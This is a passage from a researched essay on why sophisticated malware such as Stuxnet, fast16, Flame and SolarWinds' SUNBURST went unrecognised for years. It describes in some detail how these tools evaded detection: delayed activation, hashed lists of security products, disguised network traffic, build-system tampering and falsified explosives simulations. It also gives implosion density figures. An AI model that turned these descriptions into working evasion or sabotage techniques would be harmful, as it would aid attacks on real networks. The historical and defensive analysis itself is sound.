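A message from an Iranian engineer came much closer to exposing Stuxnet. The malware infected Neda Industrial Group, a company that installed control systems, on 7 July 2009. On 22 July an engineer there, writing as "Behrooz", asked for help on a Siemens user forum because every PC at his company was producing the same error message about a Step 7 library file. A clean computer developed the fault if he copied files to it from a flash drive but not from a CD or DVD, and he suspected a virus that spread by flash drive. He and his colleagues scanned their machines and found nothing. According to Zetter, the thread shows no sign that they solved the problem.

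The post appeared 29 days after the first recorded infection and 330 days before VirusBlokAda's report. If a correct suspicion counted as recognition, the lag for the 1.x versions would be under a month. But Behrooz had no file to show anyone, and his scanners reported no infection. An antivirus analyst who read the post and asked for one of the faulty library files might have found the worm in the summer of 2009.

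At Natanz, the number of centrifuges enriching gas fell from 4,920 in June 2009 to 4,592 in August and 3,936 in November. (Zetter gives 4,092 for June, but the decreases she reports and the 30 working cascades both require 4,920.) The total had fallen by exactly two cascades by August and six by November, so the figures reflect how many cascades the staff took out of use, not how many centrifuges broke. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) who visited in January 2010 noticed that centrifuges were failing at an unprecedented rate. A magazine feature quoted in Slashdot's *How Investigators Deciphered Stuxnet* adds that the agency's surveillance footage showed workers replacing them extraordinarily fast.

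The timing of the decline fits the release of version 1.001, but the evidence for a link is circumstantial. Zetter writes that the decline could also have been a lingering effect of the earlier version, and Langner points out that it could in principle have had a cause unrelated to Stuxnet. Nobody knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected. The inspectors saw broken centrifuges and Behrooz saw a faulty library file, and neither had any reason to contact the other.

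### The rebooting computers

Sergey Ulasen led the antivirus engine team at VirusBlokAda. In *The Man Who Found Stuxnet*, he described the discovery to Eugene Kaspersky, whose antivirus company had by then hired him. A customer in Iran had reported that computers were crashing and restarting for no apparent reason. Ulasen first suspected a mistake in the Windows settings or a conflict between programs, and he asked the support staff to find out what the customer had installed.

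Ulasen changed his mind when he learned that many computers on the customer's network had the same fault, including some with new Windows installations. A clash between old programs could not explain crashes on those machines. He concluded that malware was responsible and, because ordinary scans had found nothing, that it probably included a rootkit.

VirusBlokAda's partner in Iran, a security expert and friend of Ulasen's, tried to solve the problem himself and then through technical support before he contacted Ulasen directly. Ulasen was at a wedding that Saturday and spent much of it on the telephone. On the Monday he connected to an infected computer remotely and, after considerable effort, found the files. Zetter (2011) instead says Ulasen read about the reboots in his office on Thursday 17 June, the date Symantec lists for VirusBlokAda's report. If Ulasen remembers the weekend correctly,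 he probably found the files a few days before that, which would barely change the delays.

The crashes were apparently a defect. Version 0.5 deliberately crashed the computer 20 days after installing itself, but nobody traced the resulting restarts to malware at the time. Occasional crashes were too common on Windows computers to investigate, but repeated crashes across a whole network disrupted people's work.

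Ulasen and his colleagues then worked out that the program could infect fully updated computers and was signed with a stolen certificate. They tried to alert Microsoft and Realtek privately but got no proper response. Ulasen thinks a warning from a small Belarusian company had little chance of reaching anyone who could act on it. He published some details on the company's website and a security forum, then a fuller description written with his colleague Oleg Kupreev. The journalist Brian Krebs reported the story. Andreas Marx of the testing firm AV-Test put Ulasen in touch with Microsoft's security team, who started work at once. Microsoft published a warning about the shortcut flaw on 16 July, 29 days after VirusBlokAda's report.

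### From finding the worm to learning its purpose

In July 2010 antivirus companies could detect the worm, and Windows users knew how it spread, but nobody knew what it was for. Researcher Frank Boldewin found the first useful clue when he noticed that the program looked for Siemens monitoring software. By 19 July Siemens was investigating. Industrial espionage was an obvious explanation because malware usually stole data, and Langner thinks this led security experts to look in the wrong direction.

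Symantec's analysts examined the program over the following months. On 20 July they began recording traffic to its control servers, which showed where the infected computers were and whether each one had the Siemens software. On 6 August they reported that Stuxnet could place code on an industrial controller and hide it there. It could therefore interfere with machinery, but the code did not specify which machinery, so someone had to work that out from knowledge of what the controllers were likely to be connected to.

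Langner and two colleagues, Ralf Rosen and Andreas Timm, had that kind of knowledge as specialists in industrial control. They downloaded a copy of the worm after rumours spread that it might target industrial control systems. On 16 September they published their conclusion that Stuxnet was a directed physical attack on Iran's nuclear program. Langner recalls that for months nobody wanted to believe this. Symantec presented its own detailed analysis on 30 September.

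Symantec remained more cautious about the target. The summary of its February 2011 dossier still described it as an industrial system, probably in Iran, "such as a gas pipeline or power plant". Later in the dossier, the analysts noted that part of the code was written for six groups of 164 devices, which could be cascades of centrifuges. By then they had also traced the frequency converters to their two manufacturers. The Institute for Science and International Security (2010), a research group that follows nuclear programs, had already used Symantec's and Langner's work in a December report on Stuxnet and the Natanz plant.

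The code for the valve attack misled both teams. It was still present in the 1.x versions, but a missing function prevented it from running. Symantec judged it unfinished. Langner's team first assumed that the two attacks ran together, and then that the elaborate valve attack had come after the simple rotor attack. Version 0.5 showed in 2013 that the valve attack had come first. It was complete in that version, and the makers disabled it when they changed tactics. Version 0.5 also shares some code with a spying program called Flame, whereas the 1.x versions rest mainly on a different code base, which suggests that different developers wrote the later versions.

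### Where the infections began

Every time Stuxnet infected a computer, it added the date, the computer's name and its network domain to a log that each new copy inherited. A single sample therefore listed every machine it had passed through. Symantec's analysts noticed the timestamps in November 2010, but Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Iran Attack Launched From 10 Machines* reports that they had too few samples to draw conclusions. Other antivirus firms then contributed their samples. *Stuxnet, Once Again* (Mikko, 2011) describes how the Finnish company F-Secure handed over everything it had collected.

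By February 2011 Symantec had collected 3,280 different samples of Stuxnet, which recorded about 12,000 infections. All of these infections traced back to ten initial ones at five organizations with a presence in Iran. Infosecurity Magazine's *Stuxnet Was First Aimed at Five Iranian Industrial Firms* names the five organizations.

| Company | First infected in each attack | Version | Full days since compilation |
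|---|---|---|---|
| Foolad Technic | 23 June 2009 | 1.001 | 0 |
| Behpajooh | 28 June 2009 | 1.001 | 6 |
| Neda Industrial Group | 7 July 2009 | 1.001 | 14 |
| Control-Gostar Jahed | 19 July 2009 | 1.001 | 26 |
| Behpajooh | 23 March 2010 | 1.100 | 22 |
| Foolad Technic | 26 April 2010 | 1.101 | 11 |
| Kala Electric (three computers) | 11 May 2010 | 1.101 | 26 to 27 |
| Behpajooh | 13 May 2010 | 1.101 | 28 |

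The dates depend on the clocks of the infected computers, some of which may have been wrong. The samples also cover only part of the outbreak. By 29 September 2010, Symantec's monitoring of the control servers had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 per cent of them in Iran. The logs trace only the 12,000 infections they record to the ten machines, although Dark Reading writes that all 100,000 go back to them.

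The infection chains recorded in the logs start outside Natanz, at industrial companies that probably had some connection with the plant. This contradicts a popular story that Stuxnet "escaped" from Natanz when an engineer connected a laptop to an infected controller. Langner adds that such an escape was technically impossible, because an infected controller held only the sabotage code and not the part that infects Windows. He thinks contractors carried the worm to their other customers on laptops and USB drives, and that it spread abroad through remote connections between companies.

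### Did wider spreading expose it?

Version 1.100, the first to exploit the shortcut flaw, accounts for 69 per cent of the infections in Symantec's data. Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, calls that version's attack on Behpajooh in March 2010 the origin of that year's global epidemic. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* traces the worm from Behpajooh to another company, probably a large steel company, on 24 April, and to firms in Russia and Belarus by the summer. VirusBlokAda's report came 86 days after the Behpajooh infection. Version 0.5, which needed people to open infected project files, passed its expiry date without anyone recognizing it.

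The infection figures are weaker evidence than they seem that the worm's makers exposed it by letting it spread more widely. Most antivirus firms began to look for Stuxnet only after June 2010, when copies of the 2009 version were harder to find, and Symantec warns that it recovered few of them. Version 1.101 was almost identical to version 1.100 but caused far fewer of the recorded infections, so the number of infections may have depended largely on which computer the attackers happened to infect first. Version 1.001 could also spread by itself, but nobody outside Neda is known to have suspected it in 2009.

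Ulasen's account offers better evidence. He ruled out an ordinary fault because newly installed computers were crashing too. A worm that spreads through a network or by USB drive can soon reinfect a cleaned machine, while version 0.5 would have returned only if somebody opened an infected project on it. Automatic spread is therefore probably why the new installations crashed, which led him to suspect malware. It also meant that more machines could crash, and that one of the victims was more likely to know an antivirus analyst.

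The tools that the makers added for spreading and hiding also helped researchers recognize Stuxnet. After Ulasen's team found the files, an unknown Windows flaw and a stolen certificate persuaded them that the infection was not routine. Langner thinks that even an inattentive researcher would have seen that the new version was something big. Without such features, a small company might have added the file to its list of known malware and investigated no further. Symantec's products had already been detecting Stuxnet under the catch-all name "Trojan Horse" before 13 July, when the company gave it its own name.

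Wider spreading was therefore probably necessary for a discovery in 2010, but it would not have been enough without the crashes. Langner suspects that the attackers had become less worried about detection by 2009, and Symantec thinks they had probably completed their initial attack by the time VirusBlokAda found the worm. The later versions still contained the disabled valve attack from version 0.5, so their discovery also led analysts to conclude that an older Stuxnet must have existed.

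## How can malware lie unrecognized in researchers' own collections?

Someone uploaded a copy of Stuxnet 0.5 to a public scanning service more than five years before Symantec identified it. The gap was nine and a half years for the sabotage program fast16. Someone uploaded its main file in October 2016 to VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus products and lets researchers search them. In April 2026, when the program was more than 20 years old, the American security company SentinelOne publicly explained what the file was.

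The compile times in the table come from SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026), by Vitaly Kamluk and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, the upload date from The Hacker News (2026), and the year of the find from Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026), by Kim Zetter. Zetter dates the upload to October 2017, but SentinelOne says it happened "nearly a decade ago", which fits 2016 better.

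| Date | Event | Years since compilation |
|---|---|---|
| 30 August 2005 | Compile time of the main program | 0 |
| 8 October 2016 | Upload to VirusTotal | 11.1 |
| April 2017 | A leak of American hacking tools reveals the name "fast16" | 11.6 |
| 2019 | Guerrero-Saade finds the uploaded file | About 14 |
| April 2026 | SentinelOne publishes its analysis | 20.6 |
| May 2026 | Symantec publishes the program's purpose | 20.7 |

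If Guerrero-Saade's find counts as recognition, the malware went undiscovered for about 14 years, and researchers took roughly seven more to understand it. Both figures depend on the compile time being accurate and the program going into use soon afterwards. The program's check for a Sygate firewall supports the compile date, because Symantec bought Sygate in August 2005 and had stopped selling its products by November.

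### A wrong answer that a second computer would repeat

The uploaded file, svcmgmt.exe, looked like an ordinary Windows service, a program that runs in the background. It installed fast16 and copied it to other machines. It carried a driver, fast16.sys, which did the sabotage. The driver started with the computer and sat between the disk and the rest of Windows. When a user opened a program, the driver checked whether it had been built with Intel's compiler and contained certain sequences of instructions. If so, the driver altered those instructions as the program loaded into memory and left the file on the disk unchanged.

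The driver had 101 rules for finding and changing code. SentinelOne ran them against a large collection of software from the period, and fewer than ten files matched two or more rules. The most likely targets were LS-DYNA, which simulates crashes and explosions, and two programs for structural design and water modelling. In May, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed LS-DYNA as a target and identified another, a similar program called AUTODYN.

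Most work with these programs has nothing to do with weapons, and fast16 did not interfere with it. Symantec found that it altered simulations of high explosives compressing a very dense material. In an implosion bomb, explosives surround a uranium core and squeeze it until a chain reaction can start, so the designers need to know what pressure and density the core will reach. The main attack on LS-DYNA depended on three conditions:

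- The engineer had chosen one of three formulas that describe how high explosives behave.
- A particular value in the simulation had risen to five times its starting level.
- The simulated material had reached a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium normally has a density of about 19, and according to Symantec only the shock of an implosion can compress it to 30.

From that point fast16 reduced the calculated pressure linearly, to 1 per cent of the true value at a density of 60. The pressure would be about 5 per cent too low at a density of 31.5 and 10 per cent too low at 33. David Albright, the physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, told Zero Day that engineers would probably not have found an error of 1 to 5 per cent unusual. Some of the AUTODYN settings made larger reductions, and one cut the output to a tenth of its true value by a density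 of 40.

SentinelOne thinks fast16 spread so that an engineer who doubted a result and repeated the calculation on another computer would get the same wrong answer. It spread using Windows' own file sharing and service commands, and it checked that each new machine was on the local network. Fast16 was therefore much less likely than Stuxnet to reach a company that would call in an antivirus firm.

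Fast16 also avoided computers with security software, which were the most likely to send a copy to an antivirus company. Before installing itself, it searched the Windows registry, where programs store their settings, for 18 entries belonging to security products, including those of Symantec, F-Secure and Kaspersky. If it found one, it stopped, unless an operator had forced the installation.

### Did the engineers notice anything?

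Symantec does not know how the users of the simulations reacted. fast16 changed only single output values, so other values in the same simulation would no longer have agreed with them, and an expert might have noticed. The code suggests that somebody did. Its rules fall into nine or ten groups, each written for a different build of the simulation software, and the attackers seem to have added a group for an older version after one for a newer version. Symantec suggests that the engineers blamed the new version for their strange results and went back to the old one, which the attackers then targeted as well.

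In that case the victims had noticed an anomaly and treated it as a software fault, as the engineers at Natanz did with their broken centrifuges. The order of the groups is weak evidence, though, and Symantec calls it anecdotal. The driver that holds all the groups was compiled on 19 July 2005. If the attackers had been following their victims' software updates for years by then, they also began well before 2005, and the discovery lag is longer than the table shows.

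### A leaked name and an embedded language

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a list of driver names from a US National Security Agency (NSA) tool. Operators who had broken into a computer used the tool to check whether other hackers were already there. The list had notes on known drivers, for example that the program was friendly or that the operators should pull back. The note for fast16 was "Nothing to see here – carry on". The leak did not include fast16 itself.

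SentinelOne's researchers wanted to find the earliest Windows malware with Lua built in. Lua is a small scripting language that programmers can build into a larger program, so that operators can change what the program does without recompiling it. Flame and several other advanced spying programs contained it. Compiled Lua code starts with the same four bytes, so the researchers searched collections of malware from the mid-2000s for those bytes and other traces of the language, and one of the results was svcmgmt.exe.

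svcmgmt.exe looked unremarkable apart from one line of text, a build path, which records where the compiler stored a debugging file on the programmer's computer. The path ended in "fast16.pdb" and ran through a folder for drivers, although svcmgmt.exe was not a driver. This path led the researchers to fast16.sys and connected both files to the leaked list.

In NPR's *Can computer hackers get inside your mind?*, Guerrero-Saade told the story in a different order, saying that he noticed the odd entry in the list and then went looking for the file behind it. The two accounts are consistent if the name was his reason to search and Lua was his method. In both versions, the link between the file and the name depended on a line that the developers could have removed before they used the program.

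After finding the file, Guerrero-Saade tried for months to work out what it did, then moved on to other projects without an answer. Early in 2026 he asked Kamluk to test whether AI models could work it out. Kamluk wanted a correct answer to judge the models against, so he analysed the program himself for about two weeks and then had the models check his work. AI has a larger role in Zero Day's account, in which the two men decided to use it to determine the program's purpose. NPR's account, followed here, is probably more reliable because it is more detailed and quotes Kamluk.

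Even then the researchers knew only that fast16 corrupted precise calculations. Shortly after their report, Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* analyzed the code that altered the results and recovered the fivefold threshold, the straight-line reduction and several constants, including 60, 48 and 19. But the code did not show what the numbers measured, and Reversemode guessed that the attackers wanted to falsify the strength of materials. Symantec's analysts later interpreted 60 and 48 as densities, and 19 is close to the normal density of uranium. The analysts had help from the Institute for Science and International Security, whose staff knew how a bomb designer would use such a simulation. Langner's knowledge of industrial control had helped explain Stuxnet's code in the same way.

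### Five years before Stuxnet, or two?

The title of SentinelOne's report places fast16 five years before Stuxnet. Symantec puts the gap at about two years, and Zero Day calls the two programs contemporaneous. The three sources agree on when fast16 was compiled, but they compare that date with different events in Stuxnet's history.

| Event in Stuxnet's history | Time after fast16's compilation |
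|---|---|
| Registration of the servers for version 0.5, 3 November 2005 | 65 days |
| Upload of version 0.5, 15 November 2007 | 2 years and 2 months |
| VirusBlokAda's report, 17 June 2010 | 4 years and 9 months |

SentinelOne's figure measures the time from when fast16 was built to when Stuxnet was discovered. This exaggerates fast16's lead, since fast16 was itself discovered years after Stuxnet. Symantec's two years is a better estimate of the gap between their use, although nobody knows when fast16 first ran on a victim's computer. The server registrations also support Zetter's view that work on the two programs overlapped.

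In *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, the Chinese security company Antiy objects to the five-year claim for the same reason. Antiy praises the technical work but regards its publication as an attempt to intimidate Iran by advertising American abilities. It points to the release date, when talks had nearly collapsed and a new war seemed possible, and to SentinelOne's government contracts and well-connected executives.

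This evidence is circumstantial. Guerrero-Saade had the file by 2019, so the research began before the 2026 crisis, although SentinelOne could still have chosen when to publish. He told NPR that he contacts American and Israeli intelligence before publishing such work and that nobody objected this time. That would fit Antiy's theory, but the agencies may not have cared about a 20-year-old tool. Antiy also has a quarrel with SentinelOne, one of whose researchers had publicly attacked Antiy's terminology.

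Antiy's description of the sabotage also conflicts with Symantec's later analysis. Antiy said the errors often lay beyond the fifth or sixth significant digit and could lead engineers to build unsafe bridges and dams. Symantec found much larger errors, in simulations that bridge designers would have no reason to run.

### What the code proves, and what it does not

The code shows that fast16 tampered with simulations of explosives, spread on local networks and avoided certain security products. A nuclear weapons program is by far the most likely target, because few others would simulate explosives compressing a material to such high densities. Who built fast16, whom it attacked and whether it worked can only be inferred, with varying confidence.

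The leaked list shows that someone at the NSA knew the name by 2017 and did not want operators to investigate it. The United States or an ally may therefore have made the program, although the list does not identify its maker. When NPR asked, the NSA and the CIA neither confirmed nor denied that possibility.

The list is also the best evidence that fast16 was actually used, since the list covered drivers that operators might find on other people's computers. Guerrero-Saade argues that he could not have found the file if fast16 had never been used, but this is less convincing because Zetter suggests that the Shadow Brokers may have uploaded the file from their stolen collection.

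Albright is confident that the target was Iran, given the period and the focus on uranium, but he cannot exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. SentinelOne cites public reporting on Iran's use of LS-DYNA, including a review of Iranian modelling studies by the Institute for Science and International Security (2024), but that review covers recent work and provides little evidence about 2005. Albright adds that academic papers show both simulation programs were in use in Iran at the time. None of these researchers has identified an infected computer in Iran or anywhere else.

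Even the immediate effect is uncertain. Zero Day reports that the false pressures would have convinced engineers that their design had failed. In Symantec's test, however, the altered simulation showed the material compressing more than it should have. Symantec leaves open whether users saw a false failure, a false success or results that made no sense, but expects that any of these would have delayed the work.

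### Flame and the samples F-Secure did not know it had

Flame, which infected computers in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East, became public in May 2012. Mikko Hypponen, F-Secure's research chief, learned of it when an analyst at Iran's national computer emergency response team wrote to him about malware the team had found. F-Secure searched its archive and discovered samples from 2010 and 2011 "that we were unaware we possessed", he wrote in *On Stuxnet, Duqu and Flame* (2012). They had arrived through automatic reporting, and the system had never marked them for a closer look. Other antivirus companies found they had received copies even earlier.

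The industry missed Flame for at least two years and perhaps five, depending on which evidence one accepts. Silicon UK's *Mikko Hypponen* reports that Kaspersky dated the attacks from 2010, while a laboratory in Budapest had found related files from 2007. Hypponen called the delay a failure for his company and the whole industry.

Antivirus products of the time worked mainly by comparing programs and their activity with "signatures" of known malware, as MIT Technology Review's *The Antivirus Era Is Over* (2012) explains. Someone had to recognize a program as malicious before a signature for it could exist. Hypponen believes Flame's makers tested it against the leading products before releasing it. Flame looked like a business database system because it contained common software libraries, including Lua. A scanner strict enough to flag such a program would also have raised false alarms about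 legitimate ones.

When SentinelOne published its report on Fast16 in 2026, a decade after the upload, only one antivirus engine on VirusTotal classified svcmgmt.exe as malicious, and it did so with limited confidence.

### What a file does not bring with it

An upload record shows when a file was uploaded, but usually not which computer it came from, what other software was installed there, or what problem had made someone suspicious. Those facts would have helped most with fast16. A note that the file came from a computer simulating explosions, whose users no longer trusted the results, might have saved the researchers years.

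Running the file in a laboratory could not replace that information. On a test machine without LS-DYNA or AUTODYN, the driver would have found nothing to alter, and on Windows 7 or later it would not have run. By the time of the upload, few computers remained on which fast16 could cause the kind of trouble that had exposed Stuxnet.

Searching an archive again helps only when researchers have learned what to look for. After getting a clue from Iran, F-Secure found its old copies of Flame within days. Analysts could identify Stuxnet 0.5 once they had studied the later versions. Although fast16 is older than Flame, the clue that exposed it was its use of Lua, a design habit researchers knew from Flame and similar programs. Lua had also helped Flame pass for business software.

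SentinelOne suspects that other important attack tools remain in collections as "old but interesting" samples whose significance nobody has recognized. The discovery of fast16 alone cannot show how many there are. The company has published its search patterns so that others can check their own archives, but the patterns only match fast16 and the programs it targeted, so they won't find unrelated tools that nobody has described yet.

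## How did the SolarWinds compromise stay hidden until a victim found it?

For more than two months in 2020, customers could download SUNBURST, the backdoor at the centre of the SolarWinds compromise, from SolarWinds' own website. It was therefore much easier to obtain than fast16, which reached few people who could have understood it. Nobody recognized SUNBURST until December 2020, when the security company FireEye found it while investigating a break-in on its own network.

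SolarWinds, a company in Texas, sells a program called Orion that monitors an organization's network and manages the devices on it. Intruders broke into SolarWinds and inserted SUNBURST into Orion's updates, which customers installed. The US government later attributed the campaign to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

### Nearly two years of access

Most of the dates below come from SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* (January 2021), FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) and *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The last column gives the time to 12 December 2020, when FireEye told SolarWinds about the backdoor.

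| Date | Event | Time to 12 December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 or earlier | Intruders enter SolarWinds' network | About 23 months |
| 4 September 2019 | Earliest suspicious activity that SolarWinds had found by January 2021 | 465 days |
| October 2019 | SolarWinds releases a version of Orion containing the intruders' test code | About 14 months |
| 20 February 2020 | The intruders begin inserting SUNBURST into Orion | 296 days |
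| 24 March 2020 | SolarWinds signs the tainted file that FireEye later analysed | 263 days |
| Late March to early June 2020 | Customers can download tainted updates | About 6 to 8½ months |
| June 2020 | The intruders remove SUNBURST from SolarWinds' systems | About 6 months |
| Late November 2020 | FireEye investigates an alert on its own network | About 2 weeks |

SUNBURST went undiscovered for about 250 days, not counting the roughly two weeks it lay dormant after a customer installed it. The campaign went undiscovered for nearly two years after the attackers first entered SolarWinds.

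The published start date moved back twice in about five months. In December 2020, FireEye thought the campaign might have begun that spring. SolarWinds later moved the start to September 2019. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* repeated that date in April 2021. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* then reported signs that the intruders had been using the company's systems for at least nine months before the October 2019 test. The measured delay before discovery grew from less than nine months to 15 months and then 23.

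The estimate of how long the intruders went undetected may grow again, because SolarWinds does not know exactly when or how they got in. The company thinks they most likely exploited a zero-day in another firm's product, guessed passwords, or deceived an employee.

### Who received the update and who was hacked

SolarWinds told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 14 December that about 33,000 of its more than 300,000 customers used Orion. Fewer than 18,000 of them might have installed a tainted version, Krebs on Security (2020) reported. The 18,000 figure comes from download records, and SolarWinds puts the number of customers hacked through SUNBURST at fewer than 100. Some news reports wrongly gave 18,000 as the number of organizations the spies had hacked.

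Some customers downloaded the update but never installed it. Others installed it on a server without Internet access, where SUNBURST could not contact the intruders. A very small proportion of the servers that could reach the Internet exchanged data with the intruders' control servers. SolarWinds based this estimate on a sample of DNS data, the records of computers looking up Internet names. The company had an interest in a low number, but it says estimates by the government and other researchers agree with its own.

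CyberScoop's *How FireEye attributed the SolarWinds hacking campaign to Russian spies* gives a slightly higher count of nine federal agencies and roughly 100 companies. One possible reason is that the intruders had other ways in. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, was investigating similar break-ins at organizations where it had found no affected Orion server.

On these figures, the intruders exploited about one in 180 of the customers who downloaded a tainted update. The others could have noticed, at most, a server occasionally looking up an unfamiliar domain name.

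### How the backdoor got into a signed update

Programmers at a software company keep their source code in a shared repository, and an automated build system compiles it into the finished product. The intruders tampered with SolarWinds' build system rather than its repository, installing a program that CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped investigate, named Sunspot. According to Nextgov's *The Hack Roundup* (2021), Sunspot inserted SUNBURST by replacing a source file during the build. Cybersecurity Dive describes how it kept a temporary backup of the original file and restored it afterwards. A programmer who reviewed Orion's source code before or after the build would have found nothing wrong with it.

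The intruders first put modified code in Orion's October 2019 release to test whether they could change the software without setting off alarms or alerting its developers (Krebs on Security, 2021). TechTarget's *SolarWinds confirms supply chain attack began in 2019* says the tests continued into November. Nobody at SolarWinds noticed them, and in February 2020 the intruders began inserting the real backdoor.

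The attackers also wrote the backdoor to look like part of Orion. They put it in a plug-in that contained a lot of legitimate code, gave it a name that a SolarWinds programmer might have chosen (OrionImprovementBusinessLayer), and used an unrelated inventory routine to start it.

SolarWinds then signed the finished file, as it did every release. SUNBURST therefore carried SolarWinds' own signature, which customers expected, whereas Stuxnet's makers had needed stolen certificates. A signature shows who released a file and that nobody has changed it since, but this file was already malicious when SolarWinds signed it.

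The update's release note listed "bug fixes, increased stability and performance improvements", according to WHYY's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack*. Administrators who installed updates promptly, as they are usually advised to, were among the first to install the backdoor.

After the compromise, SolarWinds began building its software in three separate environments and comparing the results. That comparison would probably have exposed Sunspot, unless the intruders had tampered with all three environments in the same way.

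### What SUNBURST did on a customer's server

According to FireEye's analysis, when Orion loaded the plug-in, the SUNBURST backdoor checked that it was running inside the correct Orion process. It then checked how long its file had been on the disk and did nothing until a randomly chosen threshold of 12 to 14 days had passed. A laboratory that ran the update for an afternoon, or an administrator who watched the server for the first week, would have seen no malicious activity. The delay also meant that the update was no longer an obvious cause when the server began to behave oddly.

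SUNBURST continued only if the computer belonged to a Windows domain, a group of machines that an organization manages centrally. It then compared the computer's running processes, services and drivers with lists of security and analysis tools. The lists held only numbers computed from the tools' names, so searching the file for "antivirus" or a product name would have found nothing. If a listed process or driver was present, SUNBURST stopped and tried again later. It changed the Windows settings of listed services so they would no longer start, and then also waited. Unlike Fast16, which did not install itself beside security products, SUNBURST could stay on the server until they were gone.

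After these checks, the backdoor looked up an ordinary SolarWinds address to make sure it had a connection. Then it generated a name ending in avsvmcloud.com and looked that up. The first part of the name contained an identifier for the computer and an encoded form of the organization's domain name, so the intruders learned from a single lookup who had installed the backdoor. It waited from one minute to nine hours between lookups.

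The intruders controlled SUNBURST through the replies to its DNS lookups. An address in certain ranges made it shut down permanently, and another kind of reply directed it to a control server. The intruders could therefore abandon an organization that did not interest them before the backdoor did anything more noticeable than look up a domain name.

On the servers the attackers kept, SUNBURST disguised its traffic as the Orion Improvement Program, a legitimate Orion protocol. It split its messages across fields that looked like routine event reports and padded them with random data. The attackers hid their commands in the long identifiers of what looked like harmless configuration text. SUNBURST stored what it learned about the server in Orion's configuration files, where an investigator would expect data to change.

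### Separate tools for chosen victims

The intruders installed other tools to go further into a victim's network. FireEye found one called TEARDROP, which ran only in memory and read its data from a file named gracious_truth.jpg. TEARDROP loaded a customized version of Beacon, the remote-control component of Cobalt Strike. Companies buy Cobalt Strike to test their defences, but criminals and spies also use it.

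According to Microsoft, the intruders worked hard to keep SUNBURST separate from these later tools. A defender who caught Beacon would have found a familiar tool that could have arrived in many ways, and removing it would have left SUNBURST in place.

Once inside, the attackers relied more on stolen passwords than on malware. Kevin Mandia, then FireEye's chief executive, said they used "the exact right credential for everything they went into", as CyberScoop reported. Their servers had names copied from computers on the victim's network and mostly used Internet addresses in the victim's country. To run a tool on another machine, they replaced a legitimate program with it, ran it and then restored the original. Once they could log in like an employee, they deleted their backdoors.

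Some of these precautions left traces. The names on the intruders' servers appeared in public scans of the Internet, so a company could have searched those scans for its own computer names and found machines it did not own. But it would have needed a reason to look, and FireEye suggested this search only after studying the intruders' methods.

### Three inquiries that reached an Orion server

At least three organizations had looked into suspicious activity on an Orion server before FireEye found the backdoor.

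The security firm Volexity dealt with the intruders, whom it called Dark Halo, several times at an American think tank. In early 2020 they read a user's email despite two-factor authentication. According to *volexity news* (2021), a set of notes on the firm's reports, the intruders had stolen the user's password and the secret key that linked the mail system to Duo, the service that checked the second proof of identity. With the key, they could pass that check without the user's phone. SolarWinds had not yet released SUNBURST, so this break-in did not depend on it.

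The intruders returned in June and July, this time apparently through SUNBURST, and copied a user's email. Volexity deduced that the think tank's SolarWinds server was the likely source. But it did not fully understand how the breach had happened and therefore "was not in a position to report the circumstances" to SolarWinds, as quoted in Vumetric's *Group Behind SolarWinds Hack Bypassed MFA to Access Emails at US* (2020). Volexity published its account only on 14 December, the day after FireEye's report.

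Volexity already knew the intruder and had guessed correctly about the server, but it had no proof that the software was at fault. Even a tentative warning to SolarWinds might have helped, since the company had by then heard from another customer.

That customer was the US Justice Department, whose case Kim Zetter revealed in *Wired* in 2023. According to Cybersecurity Help, the department noticed unusual traffic in late May 2020 from a server running a trial version of Orion. ReversingLabs adds that Mandiant and Microsoft were also involved, and that the investigators asked SolarWinds for help. The company's engineers could not find a vulnerability in their code. In August the department bought Orion, which suggests that it no longer considered the product dangerous.

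Orion's source code would have looked clean if the engineers examined it, because the backdoor was only in the compiled product. They were also looking for a vulnerability, which is usually a programmer's mistake, but the cause was code someone had added deliberately. Mandiant belonged to FireEye, so the company that exposed SUNBURST in December had helped investigate it half a year earlier.

This was probably the best opportunity of the three. In late May the intruders could still insert SUNBURST into new builds, and customers were still downloading it. Discovery then would have come about two months after the signing in March, rather than 263 days after it. The intruders removed SUNBURST from SolarWinds' systems in June. They had access to some employees' email and could have read about the inquiry, but there is no evidence that they did. They may have removed it because they already had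 all the access they wanted.

The last of the three inquiries was at the security company Palo Alto Networks, whose own software blocked an attempt to run Beacon on one of its Orion servers in 2020. The company informed SolarWinds, which again failed to find the cause. A company that has blocked the visible attack has less reason to ask how Beacon got onto the server. The defence caught Beacon but missed the backdoor that had delivered it, as the intruders had intended when they separated the two tools.

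In January 2021, SolarWinds mentioned two earlier customer incidents without naming the customers. Holland & Knight's *Court in SolarWinds Case Blows Down SEC's Cyber Enforcement Authority* (2024) identifies them as Palo Alto Networks and the executive office of the US Trustee Program, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcy cases. SolarWinds says it investigated the first incident with the customer and two outside security companies, which fits what Zetter found about the Justice Department.

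By the autumn of 2020, two customers who may not have known about each other had reported strange behaviour on Orion servers to SolarWinds. The SEC later sued the company and, according to Alston & Bird (2023), alleged that a SolarWinds security employee wrote in an October 2020 message that he had "lied" when a customer asked whether the company had seen similar activity. The customer was probably Palo Alto Networks, although SolarWinds dates the second incident to November. If the allegation is true, the customer would have learned from an honest answer that the suspicious activity was not confined to its own network.

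SolarWinds did not have to warn investors about the two incidents, at least on the facts that the SEC presented. According to Morrison Foerster's *The SEC’s Risk Disclosure and Controls Claims Against SolarWinds*, a judge ruled in July 2024 that the company's existing statements about cyber risk were sobering enough. Other Orion customers therefore had no public sign of a problem before December 2020.

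### Why EINSTEIN missed it

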